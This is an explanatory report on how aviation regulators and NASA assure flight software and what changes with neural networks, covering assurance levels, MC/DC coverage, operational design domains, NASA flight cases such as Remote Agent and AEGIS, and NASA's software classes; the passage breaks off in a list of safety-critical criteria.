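# Assuring AI in spaceflight and aviation: the requirements of NASA and the aviation regulators

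## How flight software is assured, and what a learned component changes

Assurance is the planned work and evidence that justify confidence that a system is safe and does its job. For a civil aircraft, it leads to certification, a regulator's formal finding that the aircraft and its equipment meet the safety rules. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. NASA is responsible for its own spacecraft and has its own classes for their software, but its engineers, like the regulators, must work out what someone would have to show before an AI system may steer, land, navigate or diagnose a craft.

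Engineers check flight software by tracing each written requirement to the code and its tests. This is difficult with a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI. Engineers choose the network's task and collect examples, and a training procedure then adjusts thousands or even billions of numbers until the outputs fit the examples. Nobody records why any one number has its value, so there is little to trace.

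### Automation, autonomy and learning

Much of what people call AI in a cockpit is long-established automation, which carries out a fixed task under fixed instructions. An autopilot that holds an altitude is an example. Autonomy is a system's ability to choose and carry out actions without a person directing each one. It does not require machine learning, since a rover can steer around rocks using rules that engineers wrote by hand. Machine learning is a way of making software, and the resulting software need not be autonomous. A neural network may only suggest a cruising altitude, which the pilot is free to ignore.

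Autonomy mostly raises questions about who is in charge and who can intervene, whereas a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data, raises the question of how to know what the software will do. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, separates these issues by leaving problems in how crews work with automation to human factors, a field with decades of aviation experience, unless the use of AI adds a risk that other automation lacks.

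The roadmap also separates "learned" from "learning" AI. Learned AI finishes training before it enters service, and its parameters then stay fixed. The manufacturer may collect data in flight and use it to train a better version, but each new version goes through assurance before installation. Learning AI keeps changing in operation, so nobody can approve every version, and the evidence would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA gives learning AI a lower priority and expects its assurance to remain a research topic for more than three years, so work toward approval concentrates on learned AI.

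Freezing a network helps because a frozen network is ordinarily a fixed calculation that returns the same output for the same input. Engineers can therefore repeat a test and reproduce a fault, but they still cannot tell from the tests they have run what the network will return for an input they have not tried.

### From hazard to design assurance level

The civil process starts with a functional hazard assessment of the aircraft and its systems, not with the software. Engineers list their functions and work out what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong in each phase of flight. For example, if an automatic landing system shuts down with a clear warning while the aircraft is still high, the crew flies the approach by hand. If it gives false guidance just above the runway and nobody notices, people may die. The same system therefore has several failure conditions, and engineers classify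 each by severity.

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance circular for large aeroplanes, lists the classes and their target rates. It accompanies an FAA rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024). Each class corresponds to a design assurance level (DAL), which sets how strictly developers must build and check a component.

| Failure class | Typical effect | Highest accepted average rate per flight hour | Usual level |
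|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload; possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of margin; actions well within the crew's abilities | about 10⁻³, with no calculation required | D |
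| No safety effect | Inconvenience | none | E |

A rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is one occurrence in a billion hours. The figure comes from a rough calculation that the FAA recounts in an appendix. In the 1960s, British officials preparing to certify Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all such causes together. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each. The target therefore applies to a single failure condition, and the allowance for the whole aircraft is larger. Regulators kept the number because the aircraft they approved with it were acceptably safe in service.

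Besides the number, the rule requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Multiple failures count as one unless the applicant can show that they are independent. This is why airliners have duplicate computers, sensors and hydraulic lines.

Failure rates are useful for parts that wear out, such as pumps, because manufacturers can estimate how often they fail. Software does not wear out, and a mistake in it produces the wrong result every time the triggering conditions arise. The FAA therefore distinguishes a failure, in which a part no longer functions as intended, from an error, such as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. An error may cause a failure, but it has no failure rate of its own. Engineers can find the errors in simple equipment by testing every case. Testing every case of a complex system is impossible when engineers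 cannot enumerate all its states, and impractical when there are too many to test.

Development assurance fills that gap with planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. The worse the possible outcome of a failure, the higher the assurance level and the more of this work developers must do. Calling software "level A" therefore describes how strictly it was developed, not a measured failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

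The assurance level needed also depends on the kind of aircraft. For a small drone, the FAA suggests that level D may be enough even where a fault could lead to loss of control. It wants the industry to gain experience with AI in such applications first.

### Requirements, code and tests

Flight software assurance in aviation relies mainly on two industry standards. ARP4754B, from the engineering society SAE, covers the development of aircraft and systems, including the assignment of assurance levels. DO-178C, from the American standards body RTCA, covers software, and RTCA's European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the same text as ED-12C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises the software standard as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of meeting the rules, so the law allows other kinds of evidence. EASA's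 *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) uses the same phrase and adds that any alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety.

DO-178C centers on traceability, which means documented links in both directions between each requirement, the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For example, a system requirement might say that ground spoilers, the wing panels that reduce lift after touchdown, must not deploy in flight. Developers derive a high-level requirement that the software command deployment only if the wheels carry weight and the throttles are at idle. At levels A to C, they refine this into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from. A programmer then writes a line beginning "if weight-on-wheels and throttle-idle". Testers write their tests from the requirements, and reviewers check every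 link. Code that traces to no requirement is suspect, as is any requirement that has no test.

*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, sets out the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. The two main steps at level D are that the high-level requirements faithfully refine the system requirements and that the finished program satisfies the high-level requirements. This argument supports a claim of safety only if a separate safety process has produced the right system requirements. Holloway and Graydon also found several places where the standard gives no reason why the evidence it lists should suffice. These gaps are tolerable while the technology stays familiar, but they make it hard to judge whether a different kind of evidence could replace the kind listed.

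This approach has a good record, though some descriptions overstate it. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. That claim depends on a narrow meaning of "failure", in which software fails only if it does not meet its requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, as its requirements specified, but the requirements were wrong. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its requirements, from validation, which checks whether the requirements are right.

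### Structural coverage and MC/DC

Once the requirements-based tests pass, developers following DO-178C at levels A to C measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program those tests exercised. Level C calls for statement coverage, in which every statement runs at least once. Level B adds decision coverage, in which every decision comes out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

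The wing-panel rule has two conditions, weight on wheels and throttle idle. One test with both true runs every statement. A second test with both false completes decision coverage. But suppose the programmer typed "or" where the requirement has "and". Both tests still pass, and the panels can now deploy in flight whenever the pilot closes the throttles. MC/DC needs three tests:

| Weight on wheels | Throttle idle | Deploy? |
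|---|---|---|
| true | true | yes |
| false | true | no |
| true | false | no |

The outcome changes between the first and second tests, which differ only in the weight on the wheels, and between the first and third, which differ only in the throttle. Either of the last two tests would expose the mistaken "or".

The reduction in tests from using MC/DC grows with the number of conditions in a decision. A decision with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, compared with 2ⁿ to test every combination. Avionics code has contained decisions with more than 36 conditions. With 36 conditions, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while testing every combination needs about 69 billion and would take about 22 years at a hundred tests a second.

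Coverage is useful mainly for finding missing requirements and code that no requirement calls for. If the tests cover all the requirements and some code has still not run, one of these is the cause. This works because programmers tend to put different behaviour in different branches, so a branch that has not run suggests untested behaviour.

### Full coverage of a neural network

A neural network has hardly any branches. It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

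A network with one input *x* and two such units is enough to show the trouble:

- first unit: *h*₁ = max(0, *x*)
- second unit: *h*₂ = max(0, *x* − 1)
- output: *y* = 1000 × (*h*₁ − 2*h*₂)

Suppose the correct output is always 0, and the tester tries *x* = −1 and *x* = 2. At −1 both units give 0, so *y* = 0. At 2 the units give 2 and 1, so *y* = 1000 × (2 − 2) = 0. Both tests pass. Together they run every line and exercise each unit both off and on, which is all MC/DC requires for a decision with a single condition. But the output is 1000 at *x* = 1 and −1000 at *x* = 3.

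The measure is even weaker for real code, which usually handles all the units in one loop with a single "if". The input *x* = 0.5 turns the first unit on and leaves the second off, so the "if" takes both outcomes and coverage is complete after one test. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that, for neural networks generally, a single test case can yield 100% coverage. They work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, companies that would have to produce the evidence.

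A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights and on which units are on together. A ReLU network with 300 units, tiny by current standards, has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, a number with about 90 digits. Many of these patterns can never occur, but each one that does can give a different formula from input to output. Code coverage checks that the code for multiplying and adding has run, which is still useful to know but is almost no evidence that the network's outputs are correct.

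### What else stops working

A learned component causes difficulty before the coverage step, when engineers write the requirements. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that receives a camera image taken on approach and returns the positions of four runway keypoints, such as the corners. Other software can calculate the aircraft's position from those points and the known shape of the runway. The system requirement, to locate the corners to within a stated error, is easy to write. The requirement at the next level down is harder, because it must specify what a runway looks like in pixels. A runway may be grey, black, wet and shining, or half hidden by haze, and from several kilometres away it may be less than ten pixels wide. Engineers use a network largely because they cannot write that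 specification in full.

According to the FAA, a learned component breaks a link in requirements traceability. In ordinary development, engineers derive each lower-level requirement from the one above it and can explain the step. With a learned component, the lower-level requirements are in effect the trained network itself, with its thousands of weights. Reviewers can still check that the onboard program reproduces the network faithfully, but nobody can trace a particular weight to a particular requirement above the network.

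For a learned component, data replaces the detailed requirements, so a gap in the data is like a missing requirement, but harder to spot. The runway images that Valentin and colleagues used come from two simulators and two satellite image sources, each with a different appearance. A network can reduce its training error by using incidental features, such as haze or colour, that correlate with the right answer in those images but may not do so elsewhere. The usual check is to test the network on data held back from training. If the held-back images come from the same sources, they contain the same correlations, and a network that relies on those correlations will still score well.

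Small changes in the input can also have larger effects than expected. For the landing task, Valentin and colleagues put the tolerance for keypoint errors at around two pixels. Larger errors may shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the approach path. An ordinary program's output can also change abruptly at a threshold, but the programmer put the threshold there and can test on both sides of it. In a trained network, nobody chose where the output changes abruptly, and finding those places is itself a research problem.

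A network can also give a wrong answer when the camera, the processor and the code are all working correctly. Conventional software can fail without a broken part too, but an investigator can usually find and correct the faulty line or requirement, whereas in the network no line is at fault. Engineers normally prepare for failures with a failure modes and effects analysis, which goes through the ways each part can fail and traces the consequences up through the system. The FAA warns that a learned component's abnormal behaviour may be unidentified, and may be identifiable only in part, if at all. Duplicating the component helps little, because two copies of one frozen network that receive the same image will make the same mistake, and so do not meet the rule about independent failures.

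In April 2021 a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE put these worries on record in AIR6988, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns*. The committee assessed whether the existing standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems were compatible with machine learning. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, the committee concluded that the traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. Its concerns included specifications that consist of data, training sets with gaps, unintended behaviour that normal verification may miss, and results that neither designers nor users can explain. It also noted that a network's performance is measured statistically, and that the conventional systems around the network have to allow for that uncertainty. The committee went on to draft a machine-learning standard, ED-324/ARP6983.

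Hazard assessment, failure classes and assurance levels still apply to a learned component as they do to any other, because they concern what happens to the aircraft. The FAA treats the trained model as a mathematical function and regards implementing that function in software or hardware as an entirely traditional task. But the model is trained on powerful ground computers and runs on a much smaller one in the aircraft, so developers must show that the transfer has not changed its outputs.

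An operational design domain (ODD), which states the conditions in which a learned component is meant to work, can partly substitute for the missing specification. For the runway network, an ODD might specify daylight, visibility of at least five kilometres, a paved runway free of snow, and an aircraft within three degrees of the runway's centreline. Engineers can use the ODD to decide what data to collect and which tests to run, and an onboard monitor can check some of the conditions in flight. The ODD narrows the problem considerably, but it describes the world outside the aircraft, while the network receives pixels. Any one set of conditions allows an enormous number of images. Valentin and colleagues point out that the network can still fail to pick out the features it needs in an image taken well inside the ODD.

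## What NASA has flown, and how each system was checked

Software has made decisions aboard NASA spacecraft since the 1990s, mostly by following rules that engineers wrote by hand, so NASA has more flight experience with autonomy than with machine learning. The flight record covers a deep-space probe, a fighter aircraft, two Mars rovers, a Mars helicopter and a few recent experiments in orbit.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

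NASA launched the Deep Space 1 probe in October 1998 to test new technology. Controllers normally send a spacecraft a timed list of commands. For parts of one week in May 1999, they instead gave a program named Remote Agent goals, such as photographing asteroids for navigation or running the ion engine. Its planner turned the goals into a schedule, and its executive issued the commands to carry it out. A diagnosis program compared the spacecraft's behaviour with a model of its parts, worked out what had failed and suggested a recovery. Engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) wrote the models and rules, and no part of the system was trained on data.

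Every command from Remote Agent passed through a small conventional program that could cut the agent off. Either ground controllers or the spacecraft's own fault protection could disable the whole experiment with a single command. The mission also barred the agent from turning off the camera, for fear of temperature effects, and limited engine thrust to about 12 hours.

The most realistic testbeds for the Remote Agent used spare flight hardware and ran in real time, and one of them allowed only ten tests in four weeks. The team therefore ran most of its tests on cheaper simulators, according to *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999). These tests covered about 200 variations of the planner's starting state and goals, hundreds of likely faults for the diagnosis program, and 20 scenarios for the whole system. The team then ran six fault scenarios on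 a mid-level testbed, and little beyond the normal plan on the most realistic ones. Nayak and colleagues count more than 800 bugs found and fixed in six months, but *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues) gives 100 to 200 in 18 months.

More tests of the same kind would still have missed some problems. The planner's testers had assumed the spacecraft needed at most 20 minutes to turn, but real turns could take over an hour. Their test generator covered every pair of parameter values, but one problem depended on three values at once: the engine's start-up time, the time to the next navigation window and the length of a turn. Late in the project, the team worked out by hand the 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change, and tested 88 starting times around them. These tests exposed two more bugs and showed that the planner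 would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of possible starting times. The team prepared a procedure for that case.

By then, fixing a bug had become risky, because each fix altered software that had already passed its tests. A review board rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, including six of the last ten. The team often left a known bug unfixed and restricted the flight plan to avoid it.

Remote Agent took control on 17 May 1999. Early the next morning, it failed to switch off the ion engine on schedule. The spacecraft was in no danger. Controllers gathered data and stopped the experiment with about 70% of its objectives met.

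Two parts of the executive had stopped, each waiting for a signal from the other. When one of them had nothing to do, it checked a counter to see whether a new signal had arrived, and went to sleep if none had. If a signal arrived after the check but before the sleep, that part missed it. Its partner was waiting for it to send a signal, so neither ran again. The fix is to put the check and the sleep in a single critical section, a stretch of code that nothing may interrupt.

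The fault depended on such exact timing that it had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system tests. Nicola Muscettola, one of the developers, told McHale, a trade journalist, that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the fault.

Yet two years earlier, Havelund and colleagues at Ames had found an error of the same form in another part of the executive. They used a model checker, a tool that takes a simplified model of a program and tries every order in which its concurrent parts could run. They spent about 12 person-weeks reducing some 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. The checks then took seconds and exposed five errors, four of them timing faults. But this was a trial of the method that covered only part of the executive, and it ended before programmers wrote the code that failed in flight.

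When the group heard about the failure, it asked to try again. It received the source code on a Friday, without being told where the fault was. Some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines, partly because they recognised the pattern from 1997. By Sunday the others had a model in which the checker found the deadlock.

This is good evidence that an exhaustive check can find timing-dependent faults that thousands of test runs miss. The check depended on people being able to read the code and reduce it to its essentials. They did this informally, so a clean result would not have ruled out errors in the details they left out.

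The team wrote a patch, but the mission declined to send it because there had been too little time to test it. Remote Agent flew a new six-hour plan that Friday with the bug unfixed, since a second deadlock was very unlikely in so short a run. During the run, some supporting software failed to confirm that the engine had changed state, and Remote Agent correctly stopped the engine's start-up sequence. It then met the remaining objectives.

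### A network that learned in flight

NASA had put a neural network in an aircraft's control system well before the current wave of AI. *Flight Test of an Intelligent Flight-Control System* describes an F-15 test in which a network supplied values for the aircraft's stability and its response to the controls, and a conventional algorithm used them to set the control law. The programme's second generation let networks learn during the flight, which makes it an example of what the FAA calls learning AI. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, reports its 2006 flights on a heavily modified F-15 with a pilot aboard. The aim was to keep a damaged aircraft flyable without telling the control system what had broken.

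A conventional controller compared the aircraft's motion with that of an ideal aircraft and calculated how to move the control surfaces. The networks, one each for roll, pitch and yaw, added corrections. Each network was tiny by current standards, essentially a weighted sum of its inputs. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes describe the learning rule in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*. While the gap between actual and ideal motion exceeded a threshold, the rule adjusted the weights 80 times a second. A damping term and fixed limits kept the weights from growing too large.

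The aircraft had four copies of its main flight computer, but the networks ran on a single research computer. The engineers therefore planned for the worst command it could send, a sudden and sustained demand for full movement of a control surface. Their original monitor switched the networks off when the aircraft exceeded set limits, such as a maximum acceleration. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes a simulation in which the monitor responded too late. It switched the networks off at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g.

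The replacement limiter monitored the networks' commands instead of the aircraft's motion. It set a window around each command, and the window could shift only slowly. A network could make small corrections quickly within the window, or large ones gradually. If a command reached the edge of the window, the limiter slowed the command and signaled the network to stop learning. If the command stayed at the edge for more than a fraction of a second, the conventional control laws took over. In the same simulated failure, the peak fell to about 2.3 g.

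Before flying a later version, the engineers simulated a runaway command at every half-second of each test manoeuvre, which gave 40 runs for a 20-second manoeuvre. If a run loaded any part of the airframe beyond 80% of its design limit, they did not fly that condition unless further runs with recorded pilot inputs showed a lower load. They could do this without knowing what the networks would learn, because the simulations tested how much harm any command could do.

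To test whether the networks helped, NASA simulated damage in flight. In one set of tests, software froze the left stabilator, a tail surface that controls both pitch and roll. Two pilots rated the handling with the networks off and on, using the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The results were mixed. One pilot's rating for bringing the gunsight onto a turning target improved from 5 to 3 with the stabilator frozen in its normal position. The other pilot's rating for pitch control in the same task worsened from 2 to 5 when the stabilator was frozen two degrees away from that position. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found no consistent improvement in formation flying. Pitch response was generally better, but the aircraft tended to oscillate in roll as the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response went out of phase.

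The pilots were adapting too, which made the networks' contribution hard to measure. One pilot, new to the frozen stabilator, rated the handling 6 and 5 on the two parts of the formation task with the networks off. On a later flight with the same failure, and the networks again off, he rated it 3 and 3. Practice had removed much of the difficulty that the networks were supposed to remove. Bomben and colleagues suggest using guest pilots who have not practised on milder failures. They also report that the system needed a great deal of tuning to work across its flight range, which they say "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure."

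The programme provides much stronger evidence that the networks could be contained than that their learning worked. The limiter worked without nuisance trips in normal flying, although it disengaged the networks a few times during aggressive manoeuvres. But the pilots rated the handling at only one combination of speed and altitude, with failures the engineers had chosen beforehand.

### Choosing rocks on Mars

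AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) chooses targets for instruments on Mars rovers. After a drive, a rover often has hours of daylight left, but scientists on Earth have not yet seen its new surroundings. AEGIS takes a picture, finds the edges of rocks, and measures the size, brightness, shape and distance of each one. It discards unsuitable rocks and ranks the rest by criteria that scientists have set. The rover then fires a laser at the top-ranked rock, and a spectrometer measures its composition from the light of the vaporised material. Engineers wrote the method by hand, and it runs on a 133 MHz processor in a few minutes.

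NASA first tried the targeting software AEGIS on the rover Opportunity in 2010 and has used it routinely on Curiosity since May 2016. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2017) reports that over 2.5 kilometres of new terrain, AEGIS picked the most desired type of material more than 93% of the time, compared with about 24% expected from blind aiming. The sample was modest, since Curiosity used AEGIS 54 times in the first 11 months, according to *Software on Mars rover allows it to pick research targets autonomously* (Yirka, 2017). For the first four years, NASA JPL gives a rate of more than 86%, against less than 20% for blind aiming. By 11 May 2026, AEGIS had selected 596 targets on Curiosity and 293 on Perseverance.

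A poor choice of target usually wastes one measurement, but a badly aimed laser could damage the rover, and pointing the instrument too near the sun could ruin it. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) describes two layers of protection on Perseverance. First, AEGIS uses the actual position of the arm and suspension to reject targets in unsafe directions, and cancels the observation if the rover or its arm has moved since AEGIS chose the target. Second, the rover's flight software checks every command, whether a person or AEGIS chose the target, and blocks any that would fire the laser toward the rover or point the instrument unsafely. No AEGIS command on Perseverance had triggered this second layer by the time of either account.

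Engineers tested the Perseverance version of AEGIS in software and on a nearly complete duplicate of the rover. They ran trials on Mars in the spring of 2022, began using it with standard settings that May, and gave the science team adjustable settings in February 2023. During a 2.44-kilometre drive campaign in 2024, AEGIS chose 56 of the 112 targets that the laser measured.

AEGIS's mistakes are easy to explain. The usual settings favour pale bedrock, so where there are few rocks AEGIS sometimes selects a patch of pale soil between them. Once, the rover stopped on a slope facing west with the sun in the picture, and AEGIS found no usable target. The operators knew which step had failed and why, so they corrected the problem by pointing the camera away from the west on the following days.

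### Landing and driving

A landing error is more serious than a poor choice of target, because it can end the mission rather than waste an afternoon. When Perseverance reached Mars on 18 February 2021, a radio signal took about 11 minutes to travel to Earth, longer than the entire descent, so nobody on Earth could intervene. The rover was heading for Jezero crater, which has cliffs, boulders and sand traps that earlier landing systems could not have avoided reliably.

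The spacecraft used terrain-relative navigation to work out its position as it landed. A camera photographed the ground during the parachute descent, and software matched landmarks in the pictures to a map that engineers had made from orbital photographs. The design called for a position accurate to about 40 metres. The software then used a second map, on which engineers had marked the hazards, to steer toward the safest spot within reach. JPL tested the system in simulations and on flights over desert in California. The system had no learned components. Engineers chose the maps, the matching method and the rule for picking a spot before launch, and could examine each one separately. The landing succeeded, but because it was only one landing, most of the evidence for the system's reliability comes from the earlier tests.

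Perseverance's driving software, AutoNav, has a much longer record. While the rover is moving, AutoNav builds a three-dimensional map from pairs of images, calculates whether the wheels and body would clear the ground along various paths, and picks a safe one toward a goal set on Earth. People can mark areas to avoid, and if AutoNav finds no safe path, the rover stops and waits for instructions. The rover's engineers reported in 2023 that AutoNav had evaluated 88% of the 17.7 kilometres driven in the first Martian year. The longest stretch without human review was 699.9 metres. Since then the rover has also driven routes that a language model planned on Earth, but AutoNav itself is conventional software.

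The 88% figure measures how much the mission relied on AutoNav, not its error rate. It does not show how many hazards lay along the route or how many AutoNav would have missed. A rover can also nearly always stop safely, so an overly cautious error does little harm, but a lander or an aircraft has no equivalent option.

### Ingenuity's last flight

Ingenuity, the small helicopter that travelled to Mars with Perseverance, could not stop in mid-air and wait for instructions. NASA built it for up to five test flights and flew it 72 times. It tracked its own motion with a downward-facing camera. Software picked out distinctive points on the ground, such as pebbles, and followed them from one picture to the next. This worked well over the textured ground the engineers had designed it for.

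Ingenuity's last flight, on 18 January 2024, was a short hop over sand ripples with very few distinctive points. Investigators at JPL and the helicopter's co-developer AeroVironment could not inspect the wreck at close range, so they worked from flight data and photographs. In December 2024, they published what they considered the most likely course of events. The navigation system misjudged the helicopter's speed because it had too little to track, and Ingenuity touched down while still moving sideways. It hit the slope of a ripple and tilted sharply, and the strain snapped its rotor blades.

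The helicopter had left the conditions in which its navigation worked. For a learned component, those conditions would be its operational design domain. No neural network was involved, and the software had not deadlocked or crashed. The 71 earlier flights provided good evidence about the terrain they had crossed but little about smooth sand, and more flights over pebbles would not have changed that.

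### Learned software in orbit

Neural networks in orbit were first used for jobs in which an error would mean losing a picture. ESA's Φ-sat-1 satellite, launched in 2020, used one to discard cloudy images before transmission. In July 2025, JPL tested Dynamic Targeting, a system that also selects what to photograph next. It ran on CogniSAT-6, a small commercial satellite built and operated by Open Cosmos, with an AI processor from Ubotica. The satellite tilted forward to photograph the ground about 500 kilometres ahead, and software trained to recognise clouds analysed the picture. The satellite then tilted back and photographed the clear areas. It had about 90 seconds to do all this before it passed over them. If the cloud detector was wrong, the satellite took a useless picture or missed a good one.

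Other experiments used learned software to help control motion. Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, about 30 centimetres across, that flies inside the International Space Station using fans. Researchers at Stanford trained a network to suggest a path for it through the cabin. A conventional optimisation program then adjusted the suggested path until it met the written constraints, such as keeping clear of obstacles. A bad suggestion would therefore mainly add computing time. In tests on the station, the network cut planning time by roughly half in difficult cases. The obstacles were virtual, and operators could stop a run at any time.

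The US Naval Research Laboratory tried a more direct form of control on Astrobee in May 2025, using a network that issued the motion commands itself. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulation and receives a score for the results. They tested it on a robot floating on a very smooth granite table before running it on the station. Astrobee is light and slow, and its ordinary controller remained available.

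In October 2025 a team at the University of Würzburg in Germany used the same kind of training for a satellite in open space. Its network turned the small satellite InnoCube to a chosen orientation by speeding up or slowing down its spinning reaction wheels. The first test took place during a pass of about nine minutes over the ground station, and the team repeated the manoeuvre successfully. A satellite that turns the wrong way can normally recover, because there is nothing nearby to hit.

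These flights show that a controller trained in simulation can work on real hardware in orbit, which was uncertain beforehand. They lasted minutes or hours, under conditions the researchers chose, so they give almost no information about rare failures.

Operators can collect more data at low risk by running learned software in shadow mode. The software receives live measurements and records what it would have done, while the conventional system stays in control. Operators can then see where the two disagree on real data. But a controller's commands normally affect its later measurements, and in shadow mode the learned software's commands are never carried out. A small steering error that would have grown over ten seconds may appear in the record only as a series of small differences between the two systems.

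### Rule-based autonomy as evidence for learned autonomy

In these cases, how far NASA trusted a system depended on its safeguards and on how serious an error would be. Remote Agent had an off switch, AEGIS has the rover's own safety checks, and the F-15 had a limiter, conventional control laws and a pilot. For the Mars landing, which could not be retried, NASA used hand-written code to match the terrain to maps prepared in advance. NASA used the learned systems where a mistake would spoil a picture or a repeatable manoeuvre, or where other software or a pilot could take over.

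Decades of successful autonomy partly justify trust in learned autonomy, because some protections do not depend on how the software inside them reaches its decisions. If engineers replaced the rock-finding part of AEGIS with a neural network, Perseverance's safety checks would still prevent it from firing its laser at itself. The F-15's limiter was effective even though nobody knew in advance which weights the networks would learn. Experience with testbeds, staged introduction and outer safety checks therefore applies to learned systems too, provided that the checks can detect a dangerous command in time.

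Confidence in the decisions themselves does not carry over to neural networks. When Remote Agent stopped, engineers traced the fault to a missing lock within a day, and a separate group demonstrated the fault from the source code over a weekend. When AEGIS targeted soil by mistake, its operators could identify the measurement that caused the error. In both cases, they could then work out when the problem might recur and how to prevent it. Retraining a neural network after a mistake gives no such assurance.

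Even for conventional software, a good record is evidence only about similar conditions. Ingenuity's navigation failed over unfamiliar sand, using the same kind of software that had worked on dozens of earlier flights. Those flights did not show that the software would work over new terrain, so they are weak evidence that a different program, built in a different way, would work.

The programme for *Too Distant, Too Uncertain, Too Unforgiving*, an October 2026 short course at Caltech's Keck Institute for Space Studies, included a talk by Issa Nesnas of JPL on the limits of current verification and validation and the difficulty of assuring more intelligent systems. Assurance is hardest for tasks such as landing, where no outer check can send the spacecraft back to try again. A learned landing system would need evidence about the network itself, which neither Remote Agent nor the rovers can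 provide.

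## NASA's rules for AI in flight and mission software

A neural network that NASA flies must meet all the agency's requirements for software, like any other NASA software, unless the project obtains signed relief from particular ones. NASA also recommends keeping AI out of safety-critical roles unless the appropriate authority has approved a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. NASA's approach is the most cautious of the main approaches to assuring AI, but much of the caution is in guidance that projects do not have to follow.

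### Requirements and guidance

NASA (2022) sets out its software requirements in a directive, NPR 7150.2D. Each mandatory statement contains the word "shall" and has a number beginning with SWE, for "software engineering". The word "should" marks a good practice that a project may skip. SWE-022 requires projects to follow NASA-STD-8739.8B, the *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (NASA, 2022), which lists what assurance staff must do to check that a project has met each requirement. Assurance staff also audit the project at least every two years, according to *Software Assurance*, NASA's guidance page on SWE-022.

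That page belongs to the agency's online software handbook, NASA-HDBK-2203, which NASA describes as "not a requirements document, only an informational document". The handbook's main page on assuring AI is Topic 8.25, *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*. A companion page, Topic 7.25, covers AI and software engineering. Both are guidance. Topic 8.25 has a section headed "Policy Statement", but every item in it is something projects "should" do.

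AI tools helped write some of the handbook. According to NASA's update log, "AI raw content" was added to dozens of its pages in August and September 2025, including the guidance on safety-critical software. This is another reason, besides the legal one, to give the directive's wording more weight where the two documents differ.

The directive applies to NASA's own centres. It applies to contractors only as far as their contracts specify, and the same is true of JPL, which Caltech runs for NASA and which built the Mars rovers. It does not apply to software begun before March 2022.

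NPR 7150.2D expires on 8 March 2027. NASA (2026) mentioned a "forward plan for NPR 7150.2E" in a May article about the handbook, but 7150.2D was still the latest version in late 2026. A new edition would be the obvious place for binding requirements on AI, because NASA offers its advice in Topic 8.25 only "until Agency policy evolves".

### Software classes and the safety-critical label

Under SWE-020, the project manager puts each system that contains software into one of six classes:

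| Class | Software |
|---|---|
| A | Human-rated space systems |
| B | Other space systems; large aeronautical vehicles |
| C | Mission support; other aeronautical vehicles; major research facilities |
| D | Basic science and engineering research |
| E | Design concepts and general-purpose research software |
| F | Business and office computing |

The software's class determines which requirements apply. The class depends on how NASA uses the software, how much people rely on the system, how complex it is and how much NASA has invested in it. In civil aviation, by contrast, the design assurance level depends on the worst effect a failure could have. NASA deals with hazards mainly by deciding separately, under SWE-205, whether each component is safety-critical.

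Software is safety-critical if it meets at least one of five criteria:

- It causes or contributes to a hazardous condition.
- It controls or mitigates a hazardous condition.
- It controls a safety-critical function.
- It limits the damage if a hazardous event occurs.
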